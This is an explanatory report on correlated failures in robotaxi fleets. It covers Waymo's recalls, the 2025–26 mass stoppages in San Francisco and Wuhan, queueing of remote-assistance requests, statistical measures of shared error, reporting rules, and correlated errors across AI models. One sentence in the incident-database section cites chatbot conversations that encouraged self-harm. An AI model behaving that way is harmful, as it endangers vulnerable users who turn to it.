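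A shared defect causes roughly as many failures as the number of times the fleet encounters its trigger before the company fixes the software. If the fleet encounters a hazard twice a week and the fix takes six weeks, the defect will cause about 12 failures, and should cause few or none after that. Human drivers may make the corresponding mistake less often at first, but they will keep making it as long as people drive.

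Correcting faults quickly becomes more important as a fleet grows. Waymo's recall covered 444 cars in the first of these cases and 4,488 in November 2026. If each car meets a given hazard as often as before, a fleet ten times as large will have ten times as many failures in the same time. The larger fleet should also reveal the fault sooner, giving engineers a chance to fix it before failures accumulate.

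This advantage depends on the correction working. After the school-bus update, Waymo said its cars handled stopped buses better than human drivers. But Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these could have involved cars without the update, which reached the last car on 17 November.

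Work zones have proved harder, as Waymo's measures after the April events in Phoenix didn't prevent those in the Bay Area in May. The June update was meant to help cars recognise work zones, give the zones more priority over other hazards, and slow down inside them. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a work zone. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

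On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The California Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" when it barred the cars from freeways (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Potter counts the ban as the company's second halt to freeway rides in the state that year (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The recall that followed still had no final fix in late November (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

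The November events may have had a different cause from those in May. "Work zone" covers many arrangements of cones, signs and closed lanes, and software that handles one correctly may fail on another. A fleet-wide update removes a known fault from every car, but if engineers have misunderstood the problem or fixed only one version of it, the faults they missed remain in every car.

An update can also introduce a fault, as the August 2025 release did. Waymo released the school-bus correction in stages over 12 days. A gradual release limits how many cars have a new fault when its effects first appear, but it leaves the old fault in some cars for longer. The last of the 12 citations came on 14 November, nine days after the release began and three days before it reached the final car.

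## What happened when robotaxi fleets stopped all at once?

On each of three evenings between December 2025 and July 2026, dozens or hundreds of robotaxis stopped in traffic, twice in San Francisco and once in Wuhan, China. In the first case, stopped cars delayed an ambulance and got in the way of two fire crews. Crash rates leave out almost all of this harm because a stopped car blocking a junction doesn't count as a crash.

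### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to remote assistance staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer before moving.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble with them. At about 3 PM Waymo began to call some cars back because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 PM confirmation requests rose far above the usual level, and staff took longer to answer them. Some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions, which added to the jams. Waymo suspended its service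 at about 5:55 PM and began parking its cars or calling them back. It resumed service the next day wherever the power was on.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or about two per car. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Some accounts count the stops as cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA (2026), the county's transport planning authority, both refer to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, about twice as many as were in the area.

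Waymo points out that dark signals did not cause all of the stops, and that some cars were waiting in congestion, behind another stationary vehicle, or because of other people's erratic driving. That is a fair objection, but the stationary vehicle may have been another Waymo car waiting for an answer. The filing doesn't break down the stops by cause or give their length, so nobody outside the company can tell how many came from slow answers.

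The cars could usually handle junctions where the traffic signals were dark. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four signals crossed. The trouble arose because many cars needed the same small group of people within an hour.

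### What the city recorded

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) presents the city's account, including records from its fire and emergency departments. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned several driverless cars.

Three incidents affected the fire department directly:

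- At 2:20 PM the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to make room for other units.
- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 PM met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At a fire near Grant Avenue, reported at 5:32 PM, a Waymo car fully blocked the road and held up one of the units on its way there. Dispatchers called Waymo at 5:43 PM, and ten minutes later one of them was still on hold.

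Overloaded remote staff probably didn't cause the substation incident, because it happened well before the surge in requests. In seven other reports, stuck Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks its counts are too low because staff put their main work before paperwork.

Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services had a backlog too. Between about 3 and 8 PM, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response until Mayor Daniel Lurie sent a text. Lurie recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that he called Waymo's chief executive in December and asked for the cars to be taken off the road.

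The blackout also increased the need for emergency services. The city's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. The blackout therefore both stranded the cars and made each stranded car more harmful. The harm is hard to measure because people were also driving badly at dark junctions, and SFMTA says it cannot easily separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage. The delayed ambulance is the clearest case, though the filing doesn't record what happened to the patient.

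### How a queue forms

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent or how long the cars waited, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout, and each sends a request for help after every 20 minutes of driving. Thirty remote staff each take a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 1,800 an hour.

If no car had to wait, the fleet would make 2,400 requests an hour, a third more than the staff can answer, so a queue forms. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when the cars still moving make 1,800 requests an hour, the most the staff can answer. At one request per car every 20 minutes, that is 600 cars moving and 200 stopped.

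According to Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average number of stopped cars equals the rate at which cars stop multiplied by the average time each one stays stopped. With 200 cars stopped and 30 more stopping every minute, each car waits nearly 7 minutes on average (200 ÷ 30) for an answer that takes one minute to give.

The same staff could easily handle a normal day. If dark signals are rare and each car requests help once every 200 minutes of driving, about 4 requests arrive per minute. A staff member is almost always free, so each car waits about a minute, and about 4 cars are stopped at any time.

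| Driving time between requests | Requests answered per minute | Average wait, including the answer | Cars stopped at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | 4 | 1 minute | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 26 | just over 1 minute | about 28 |
| 20 minutes | 30 (the limit) | nearly 7 minutes | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 30 (the limit) | nearly 17 minutes | 500 |

Between the first row and the third, each car asks for help ten times as often, but fifty times as many cars are stopped. Most of the increase comes when requests go from one every 30 minutes to one every 20, which adds 172 stopped cars because the staff reach their limit in that range. Going from one every 200 minutes to one every 30 adds only 24. In normal weeks the staff are busy about 13% of the time, so an operator would have little reason to expect trouble.

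Fleet size has the same effect. If 80 cars instead of 800 each sent a request every 20 minutes, the staff would receive about 4 a minute and answer each one promptly. Waymo wrote that it had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A safeguard that works for a small fleet can fail in a large one even if no car drives worse, unless the staff grows with the fleet or each car sends requests less often.

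At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED. That is one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 27 in the example. A shared pool of operators handles scattered requests well because staff can shift from quiet cities to busy ones, but a blackout in San Francisco could also slow responses to cars in Phoenix. Waymo said it can add staff as demand rises, but it did not say how many it had added to handle surges.

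Unlike the car in the example, a car on a real street cannot always drive off as soon as it gets an answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may give permission to a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting for an answer. Smith suspected that poor handling of the queue could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. He was guessing at the time, and he also considered that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. Waymo's blog post later confirmed that there had been a backlog.

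Suspending the service did not immediately end the stoppages. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 PM, after the suspension. In the example, 30 staff would clear all 200 waiting cars in under seven minutes if no more requests came in. But cars that have stopped taking passengers still have to drive to a depot or a parking space, and they send more requests for help when they reach more dark junctions on the way. Some of the late reports must also have been about cars that had already been stuck for some time.

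### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

In Wuhan, the cars themselves seem to have lost contact with something they needed. Baidu's Apollo Go service had more than 1,000 cars in the city by late 2024. On 31 March 2026, police began receiving public reports at 8:57 PM that some Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

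Police in Wuhan said that numerous Baidu robotaxis had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move, and that the passengers got out unhurt (Li and Woo, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). They attributed the stoppage to a system failure, but called this a preliminary judgement and said they were still investigating. The widely repeated figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video that a Shanghai news outlet published, rather than from the official police statement.

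*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports the account of a man whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours after his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. Nobody answered his calls to customer service, and after about half an hour the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". He could have opened the door, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Videos online showed other vehicles running into the back of stopped robotaxis, so the lack of injuries was partly luck.

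数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese press commentary published a hundred days after the outage, states that 80 to 100 cars stopped where they were, as programmed, after losing their connection to Baidu's cloud platform. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang at the time of the outage that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars had stopped together.

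This explanation fits the recorded message and the timing, but Baidu has not confirmed it. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), published in September, reports that the company had still not disclosed what triggered the failure or what it had changed. In April, a Wuhan transport official had promised that the authorities would publish their investigation's findings.

If every Apollo Go car in Wuhan had lost its connection and stopped, the total should have been well above 100, unless most of the fleet was off the road at nine in the evening. Either the count is too low or the failure reached only some of the cars, perhaps those in one part of the network, and only Baidu can say which. If an accidental boundary in Baidu's systems limited the outage to a tenth of the fleet, a different fault could stop far more cars.

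### Suspension and return in China

Apollo Go's customer service first told Wang that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but on 1 April it confirmed that it had suspended rides throughout the city. By late April, China had stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to people interviewed by Bloomberg for The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to another city. The freeze also covered Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide, but their existing services continued as normal.

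In early July most of the Wuhan cars were still under covers in remote car parks. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that the national freeze ended later that month. In early August passengers could book Apollo Go cars again in three of Wuhan's outer districts. FintecDaily describes a cautious return that avoided the busy centre, and some customers in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

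The cars blocked the roads for a few hours, but Wuhan went without the service for four months, and the whole industry could not expand for about three months. The response to the failure probably cost Baidu and its competitors more than the failure itself. Regulators had reason to respond strongly because nobody had publicly explained the fault, and the cars that had not stopped might have had it too.

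### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic when crowds left the waterfront at the same time after the Independence Day fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them away. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, adds that some cars stood still for as long as 20 minutes, and that Waymo's staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach and clear them.

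Waymo said congestion had disrupted its operations, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in the incident database The Machine Record that lists no injuries. The jam would have happened without any robotaxis, and cars with human drivers can run out of fuel or charge too. But an electric car can usually idle for many hours on a full battery, so the robotaxis that ran out of charge had probably entered the jam with little left. A human driver who saw the battery running low might have pulled over or turned back early. A fleet that sends many cars to the same event, late on a busy day, can have several low on charge at once.

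At least one Waymo car also caught fire that weekend after driving over a lit firework, and Trock counts two. These fires were separate from the stoppage and look more like the failures caused by the shared defects behind Waymo's recalls.

### Comparing the three stoppages

| | San Francisco, December 2025 | Wuhan, March 2026 | San Francisco, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Blackout that darkened traffic signals | System failure, reportedly a lost cloud connection | Gridlock after fireworks |
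| Coupling factor | One pool of remote staff, and one rule about when to ask them | Probably the cloud connection, and one rule about what to do without it | Place and time, and probably low batteries |
| Cars involved | 829 in the area, with 1,593 long stops | At least 100 | Dozens stuck, several with empty batteries |
| Known harm | Ambulance 40 minutes late, two fire crews obstructed, public transport blocked | Passengers stranded for up to two hours, rear-end collisions, no injuries | Hours of added congestion |

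The Wuhan outage comes closest to a common-mode failure in the nuclear industry's sense, with one cause and one way of failing. In December, an outside cause affected every road user in the area, but many brief hesitations became long stops because the cars relied on the same staff. The July case is the weakest example of the three because most of the cars were stuck for the same reason as everyone around them, and only the empty batteries were clearly a failure of the fleet.

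The recalls mostly concerned misjudgements of the road, but the coupling factors in the three stoppages were largely staffing, communications and charging. A car that recognised pedestrians better would still have stopped in Wuhan. Testing one car at a time would also be unlikely to expose these weaknesses, because remote staff are always free to help a single test car and there are no other robotaxis on the road ahead.

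In most of the 1,593 stops in December, nobody had to fetch the car, and only a few stops are known to have held up an emergency vehicle. Harm depended on where a car stopped, how long it stayed there and whether anyone could reach the company. A fleet's total number of stops is therefore a poor measure of harm without their locations and durations, which Waymo has kept confidential.

### Why stopping is safe for one car and hazardous for hundreds

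A driverless car that can't continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, a stopped state in which the chance of a crash is low. This usually makes sense for a single car, because a stationary car can't run anybody over, other drivers can steer around it, and someone can come to collect it. The last two reasons depend on most other cars still being able to move.

Suppose an ambulance has to travel ten blocks along a street with two lanes in its direction, and it can get through a block if at least one lane is open. If each lane of each block has a 1% chance of being blocked by a stopped car, independently of the others, both lanes of a given block are closed once in 10,000 times, and the ambulance meets a closed block on about 1 trip in 1,000. If that chance rises twentyfold, to 20%, both lanes of a block are closed 4% of the time, and the ambulance gets stuck on about one trip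 in three, which is more than 300 times as often.

Smith argues that SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition too loosely. He has campaigned for four years to add a minimum requirement that a stop must meet to qualify. Without one, a company can treat a halt in the middle of a junction as an acceptable outcome.

The argument also affects how a robotaxi should be classified. A level 4 car has to handle its own difficulties, whereas a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. Smith considers a car level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for remote assistance, or if it reaches a minimal risk condition. A car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3. By that standard, many of the cars in San Francisco depended on people more than their classification implied, and their safety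 depended partly on how many people were available.

There is still a good case for stopping. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily defends the halt in Wuhan as a deliberate safety measure. A car that drives on when it can't tell whether a junction is clear may hit someone, and hundreds of cars making the same mistake may cause many crashes in one evening. Stopping replaces a risk of collisions with a near certainty of delay, which is usually a good trade even when many cars stop together. It is a bad trade when the delay holds up an ambulance, or when a car stops on a fast road where others can run into it.

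Cars can often pull over before stopping, so Smith's proposal doesn't limit them to driving on blindly or halting in a lane. Zhu made the same point about Wuhan, saying the cars should ideally have moved to the roadside. The passenger on the ring road said his car left the main carriageway once the in-car emergency system responded, so at least that car could still drive after he had spent a long time in live traffic. In December, Waymo eventually directed its whole fleet to pull over and park.

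Pulling over also requires space. An elevated road may have no shoulder, and a crowded district may not have enough free kerb for hundreds of cars at once. The first cars to stop would take the best places, and the rest would have to keep driving or block a lane. A floor that judges each stop separately would therefore help most when few cars need to stop. In a blackout or network failure, the operator also has to know how many stopped cars the streets can hold, and send cars to those streets before the remote staff fall behind.

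## How is error correlation measured from a fleet's field records?

An operator can measure how strongly its cars' failures are correlated by comparing the variation in daily failure counts with the variation expected if failures were independent. The calculation requires only an incident log and the fleet size. But most of the evidence comes from the worst days, and a log may contain only one of them, or none.

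### From daily counts to ρ

The dispersion index is the variance of the counts divided by their mean. If failures are rare and independent, the variance and the mean are nearly equal, so the index is close to 1. An index well above 1 suggests overdispersion.

Suppose an operator logs a fleet of 800 cars for 30 days. On 29 days, 10 cars stop in traffic, and on the other day, 400 do. The total is 690 stopped cars, a mean of 23 a day. Each ordinary day is 13 below the mean, and the bad day is 377 above it. Squaring these differences, adding them and dividing by 29 (one less than the number of days, the usual correction for a sample) gives a variance of 5,070. The dispersion index is 5,070 ÷ 23, or about 220.

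Solving the earlier variance formula for ρ gives

ρ = [variance / (n·p(1−p)) − 1] / (n−1)

Here n is 800 and p is 23/800, or about 0.029. If the cars stopped independently, the variance would be about 22.3. The actual variance is 227 times as large, so ρ is 226/799, or about 0.28.

Without the bad day, the count is 10 every day, so the variance and the index are zero and ρ is very slightly negative. Real counts would vary more. If stops were independent and averaged 10 a day, most daily counts would fall between 4 and 16, and the index would be near 1. In both cases, the evidence of clustering disappears because all of it came from one day.

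Independent failures can't explain that day, since they would push a 30-day index above about 1.5 only one time in twenty. But ρ is very uncertain because it depends on how often such days occur. One bad day in 30 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true frequency anywhere from one day in 6 to one in about 1,200. If the company had logged 300 days and still found only one bad one, ρ would be 0.06 instead of 0.28. A log with no bad days is also weak evidence that they are rare, since 29 ordinary days can't rule out a bad day as often as once in ten. An analyst should therefore report ρ with and without the worst day, along with the length of the log.

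The results also depend on how a company counts failures. If the bad evening ran past midnight and the log showed 200 cars on each of two days, the index would fall to about 100. The formula for ρ counts each car at most once a day, so the log has to identify the cars. In San Francisco's December blackout, for example, 829 cars made 1,593 long stops. If the fleet grows during the period, the failure counts grow too, which raises the index even if the failures are independent.

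Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway work zones provides enough dates for a rough estimate of error correlation. The known entries into work zones occurred on three of 38 days, with one, five and seven entries. For the 3,871 cars affected, the dispersion index is about 5.6 and ρ is about 0.001. Adding weeks without entries to either end of the period would barely change these figures. The estimates are crude because there may have been other entries and because a car in Los Angeles could not have encountered a closure in Phoenix.

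### Shared faults or shared conditions?

A high index shows that failures cluster, but not why. Heavy rain can raise it even if the software has no particular fault. The cause matters to an engineer looking for a defect, but much less to someone deciding how many tow trucks to hire.

The best check is a comparison with other vehicles in the same conditions, such as human-driven cars or a rival's robotaxis. Without that comparison, even the sevenfold rise in incidents that SFMTA found on the day of the blackout is hard to interpret. The agency also counted several calls about one event as a single incident, however many cars it involved, so its figures can't be used in the formula for ρ, which needs the number of cars.

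### Clustering in time and place

Daily totals for a whole fleet can hide a small cluster of errors at one junction. Epidemiologists had a similar problem in the 1960s when they studied whether cases of childhood leukaemia clustered. The Knox test, developed in that work, counts pairs of cases that are close in both time and place.

Suppose a log contains 100 stops, which make 4,950 pairs. If the two stops are within an hour of each other in 2% of pairs and within half a kilometre in 4%, about 4 pairs should meet both conditions by chance (4,950 × 0.02 × 0.04). Finding 40 would suggest that something local and temporary caused many of the stops.

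The test needs the time and coordinates of each stop, and preferably the positions of the cars that did not stop. Without those positions, a crowd of cars can look like a cluster of failures. When a match ends, robotaxis gather outside the stadium, so more of them will stop there even if each car is no more likely to stop than usual. Traffic jams have the same effect. The test can also miss a failure that affects a whole city at once, such as a lost network connection, because the stopped cars may be far apart. Clustering in time alone is a better measure for that kind of failure.

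### Before and after a software release

A company can also compare failures per mile before and after a software release. It needs to know which release each car ran each day and how far the cars drove with it. The comparison can reveal a shared defect whose failures are too scattered to affect the dispersion index.

Suppose a release halfway through a month doubles each car's daily chance of failure from 0.001 to 0.002. A fleet of 800 would then expect 12 failures in the first 15 days and 24 in the next 15. The index would be only about 1.1, well within the range of chance. But if nothing had changed, 24 or more of the 36 failures would fall in the second half only about 3% of the time. Rarer failures are harder to judge, because with 4 before the release and 9 after it, the same calculation gives 13%, even though the observed rate has more than doubled.

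Other conditions can change on the same date as a software release. If a release arrives in the week schools reopen, the cars will meet more school buses and may pass more of them illegally, whether or not the software is worse. A correction can also look more effective than it is, because companies tend to issue one after an unusually bad spell, when the failure rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

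A gradual release allows a fairer comparison of old and new software, because cars with each version drive on the same days in the same weather. The comparison works best if the company chooses the first cars at random. If it starts with the quietest city, the new release will look safer than it is. Waymo took 12 days to send its school-bus correction to the whole fleet, which would have allowed such a comparison, although 12 days is a short time to observe a rare failure.

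### Coding each event by cause

The most informative method is to investigate each failure, decide which failures shared a cause, and record how many cars each cause affected. An analyst can then estimate alpha factors, the fractions of failure events that affect one car, two cars, and so on.

In the 800-car example, suppose investigators find that the 290 stops on ordinary days all had separate causes, and that one cause stopped all 400 cars on the bad day. The log then contains 291 events, so the alpha factor for single-car events is 290/291, or 99.7%, and the mass stoppage makes up the other 0.3%. But the mass stoppage accounts for 400 of the 690 stops, so 58% of stops had a shared cause. That 58% is the fleet's counterpart to the beta factor, and a company that published only the 99.7% could make a serious problem look trivial.

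A redundant group in a reactor might have three or four pumps, but a fleet has hundreds of cars. If a separate alpha factor were estimated for every number of cars from 1 to 800, nearly all of the estimates would be zero. Bands would make more sense, such as one car, 2 to 10, 11 to 100, and more than 100.

The measured correlation depends heavily on how the analyst defines a cause. The 1,593 long stops in San Francisco look almost perfectly correlated if the analyst counts them as one event because of the blackout, but the correlation disappears if each stop counts separately. The actual correlation is somewhere between these extremes, because the stops had a mixture of causes. Without an expert's review of each stop, even Waymo can't always tell whether a car needed the remote help it received.

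*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, classified failures by cause. It used reports that companies testing cars in California had filed with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), covering 144 cars and about 1.1 million miles between 2014 and 2016. The reports described 5,328 disengagements, in which control passed from the software to a test driver, and 42 accidents. Banerjee and colleagues used software to sort the written descriptions and traced 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning system.

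In one of their cases, a Waymo test car was yielding to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over and braked, and another vehicle hit the car from behind. The takeover could be logged as a response to a "recklessly behaving road user" or as "incorrect behavior prediction", but only the second label suggests a flaw that every copy of the software might share.

The reports were also poorly suited to finding simultaneous failures. Each company used its own format. Banerjee and colleagues reproduce a Nissan entry timed to the minute and a Waymo entry that gives only the month. Bosch and GM Cruise described all of their disengagements as planned tests.

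There appear to be few published estimates of failure dependence within a driverless fleet. Studies of field records have mostly covered how often cars fail and why, rather than how many fail together. The correlation calculated here from Waymo's work-zone dates cannot replace an estimate from a full log, which only the operators have.

### What the public records contain

The main national source for the United States is NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. It covers only crashes, so it excludes incidents such as a car blocking an ambulance without touching anything. The public file gives the month and year of each crash but not the day, so readers can't tell from the dates whether two crashes happened minutes or weeks apart. One field marks reports that concern the same crash, but nothing links separate crashes that share a cause.

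Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated driving system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These fields contain most of the information an outsider would need to look for a shared defect. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) objects that narratives can help researchers and the public understand how crashes happened. NHTSA receives the full reports, so it can look for patterns that outsiders can't.

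The order doesn't require companies to report fleet size or mileage. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, the agency regards it as an early-warning mechanism rather than a way to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. Leaving out these figures is reasonable for finding defects one at a time, but it means nobody can calculate ρ from the public file.

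The order's thresholds also leave out some of the minor harm from a mass stoppage. If another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage, the company usually doesn't have to report it unless somebody is hurt or the car has to be towed. NHTSA considers such reports less likely to be useful, which is probably right for a single car, but thirty of them in one evening would be more useful.

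California's rules are better suited to measuring failures that happen at the same time. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a stoppage event as a car stopping, being unable to proceed without outside help, and staying there for a set time. Operators must report each stoppage of two minutes or more individually. For stoppages of 30 seconds or more, they report monthly figures for the fleet, such as the average and median time to resolve a stoppage.

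Each individual report must include the vehicle's identification number, the stop's start and end times, its coordinates, what the car was blocking, and how the stop ended. An analyst could use these fields to work out how many cars were stopped at any minute and where. The required fields don't include the software version or the cause of the stop. The commission's staff had proposed requiring a written description of each event, but the adopted list doesn't include one.

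Waymo, Cruise and Zoox had wanted to report only the cars that staff had to retrieve by hand. Under that rule, the San Francisco blackout would have produced at most about 64 reports instead of 1,593. Because the reporting threshold is two minutes, a surge in which hundreds of cars each wait 90 seconds would appear only in the monthly figures. For the first three months of 2025, operators reported every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help, so a fall in the numbers after March 2025 could come from the change in definition rather than the cars.

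Few people outside the commission can use the detailed reports, because operators claim that parts are confidential. The 2024 decision did not resolve those claims. The California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* web page, last updated in April 2024, listed similar claims about earlier reports as still under review, some dating from 2022.

At a conference with the commission in January 2026, Waymo's representative cited trade secrets and declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline of the blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The company disclosed the total three weeks later but maintained its trade-secret claims over the quarterly reports. In February, SFMTA wrote that San Francisco still had no access to data on the duration and location of the stops, and asked the commission to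 reject the claims.

During the rulemaking, Waymo and an industry association also warned that the public might misread data on routine stops. Some accounts of the blackout did later mistake 1,593 stops for 1,593 cars. But a city planning ambulance routes needs the times and places of stops, and it could receive them without the whole file becoming public. The case for keeping stops on public streets secret is weak, because anyone there can see them.

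California has since changed the separate reports it requires for the DMV. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new safety measures. The old disengagement reports included precautionary takeovers, but a system-failure report is required only when a test driver takes over because of a malfunction or degraded performance, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. This should make causes clearer, but analysts can't treat the old and new counts as one series.

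### AI incident databases

For AI systems other than cars, researchers often rely on public incident databases, which draw mostly on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how often people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm, so the total alone can't show which of these has increased.

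One entry may also cover one harm or very many. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 full matches for 2025, which they estimated represented about 10,000 to 110,000 harmful conversations. An analyst who treated each entry as one failure could not estimate alpha factors or ρ from such data.

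*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the same database with mandatory collision reports from California. Monthly counts of driverless-car incidents in the two records had a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The two records aren't fully comparable, since the database also covers incidents outside California, but a record so weakly correlated with reported collisions is unlikely to show when collisions cluster.

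Abraham and colleagues suggest that experts can still draw useful conclusions by combining the database with their knowledge of where companies operate. Their method assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in incidents mainly reflect how far the cars drive. That may be true on average, but it rules out much of what is relevant to shared failures, such as Waymo's August 2025 update, which made its cars worse at stopping for school buses.

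| Record | Software version | Cause | Whether cars failed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash reports (public file) | Companies may withhold it | In the narrative, which companies may withhold | No, only the month and year |
| NHTSA recall filings | Yes | Yes, as the company explains it | Partly, usually dates without times |
| California stoppage reports | Not required | Not required | Yes, but companies claim confidentiality |
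| AI incident databases | Rarely | If news reports give one | Only if news reports mention it |

Recall filings are the most useful public source on shared defects, but they exist only after a company or regulator has recognised a defect. None of these public sources gives the version, cause and timing of every failure, although an operator's own records could.

### Detecting a surge as it happens

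An operator with live data can look for clustering within minutes. After the blackout, Waymo introduced internal alerts that go off when requests for help with dark traffic signals suddenly rise. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

Sorting requests by type makes such an alarm much more sensitive. Suppose a fleet normally sends 40 requests in ten minutes, of which 2 concern dark signals. Ten extra requests would be hard to notice in the total, which varies by six or so by chance. But if dark-signal requests arrive independently, ten or more would arrive in the same ten-minute period only about once in five months, so an alarm set at ten would give few false warnings. If 50 cars reached dark junctions and each sent a request every 20 minutes, the alarm would sound after about four minutes.

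Real requests are likely to be overdispersed, because a small local power cut can affect several cars at once. The alarm would then sound more often than this calculation predicts, so a company should set the threshold from its own past counts. The threshold should be low enough to give early warning, but not so low that the alarm sounds too often and staff start to ignore it.

In December, Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after requests surged, so an alarm based on requests could have brought the suspension forward by most of an hour. An alarm based on the number of dark signals the cars detected could have given several hours' notice, but it might also have stopped a service that was still working well. An alarm based on calls from the public would have come too late, because the city received most of its reports after the suspension.

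An alarm on help requests would also miss cars that can't send any. If the Wuhan cars did lose their connection, Baidu would have received fewer messages from them. Detecting that kind of failure requires a separate alarm that triggers when many cars lose contact at once.

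## Do different AI models make the same mistakes, and how is that measured?

AI models from different developers often make the same mistakes, more often than they would if their errors were independent. Researchers can measure this more easily for AI models than for cars, because they can ask several models the same questions and compare the answers. The questions usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known correct answers.

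Suppose two models, A and B, each err on 100 of 1,000 questions, and both err on 50 of them.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 850 | 50 |
| **A wrong** | 50 | 50 |

If their errors were independent, there would be only about 10 questions that both models got wrong. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is about 0.44. Suppose each developer then releases a better model. Each new model gets 60 questions wrong, and 54 of those are questions that both get wrong.

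| | New B right | New B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New A right** | 934 | 6 |
| **New A wrong** | 6 | 54 |

The average error rate has fallen by 40%, but joint failures have risen from 50 to 54, and ρ has doubled to about 0.89. This helps anyone who relies on a single model, but anyone who runs both and checks the cases where they disagree has lost most of the benefit of the second model. If each question has only two possible answers, disagreements used to expose half of A's errors and now expose 6 out of 60.

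Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split joint failure into two parts, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates:

Joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)]

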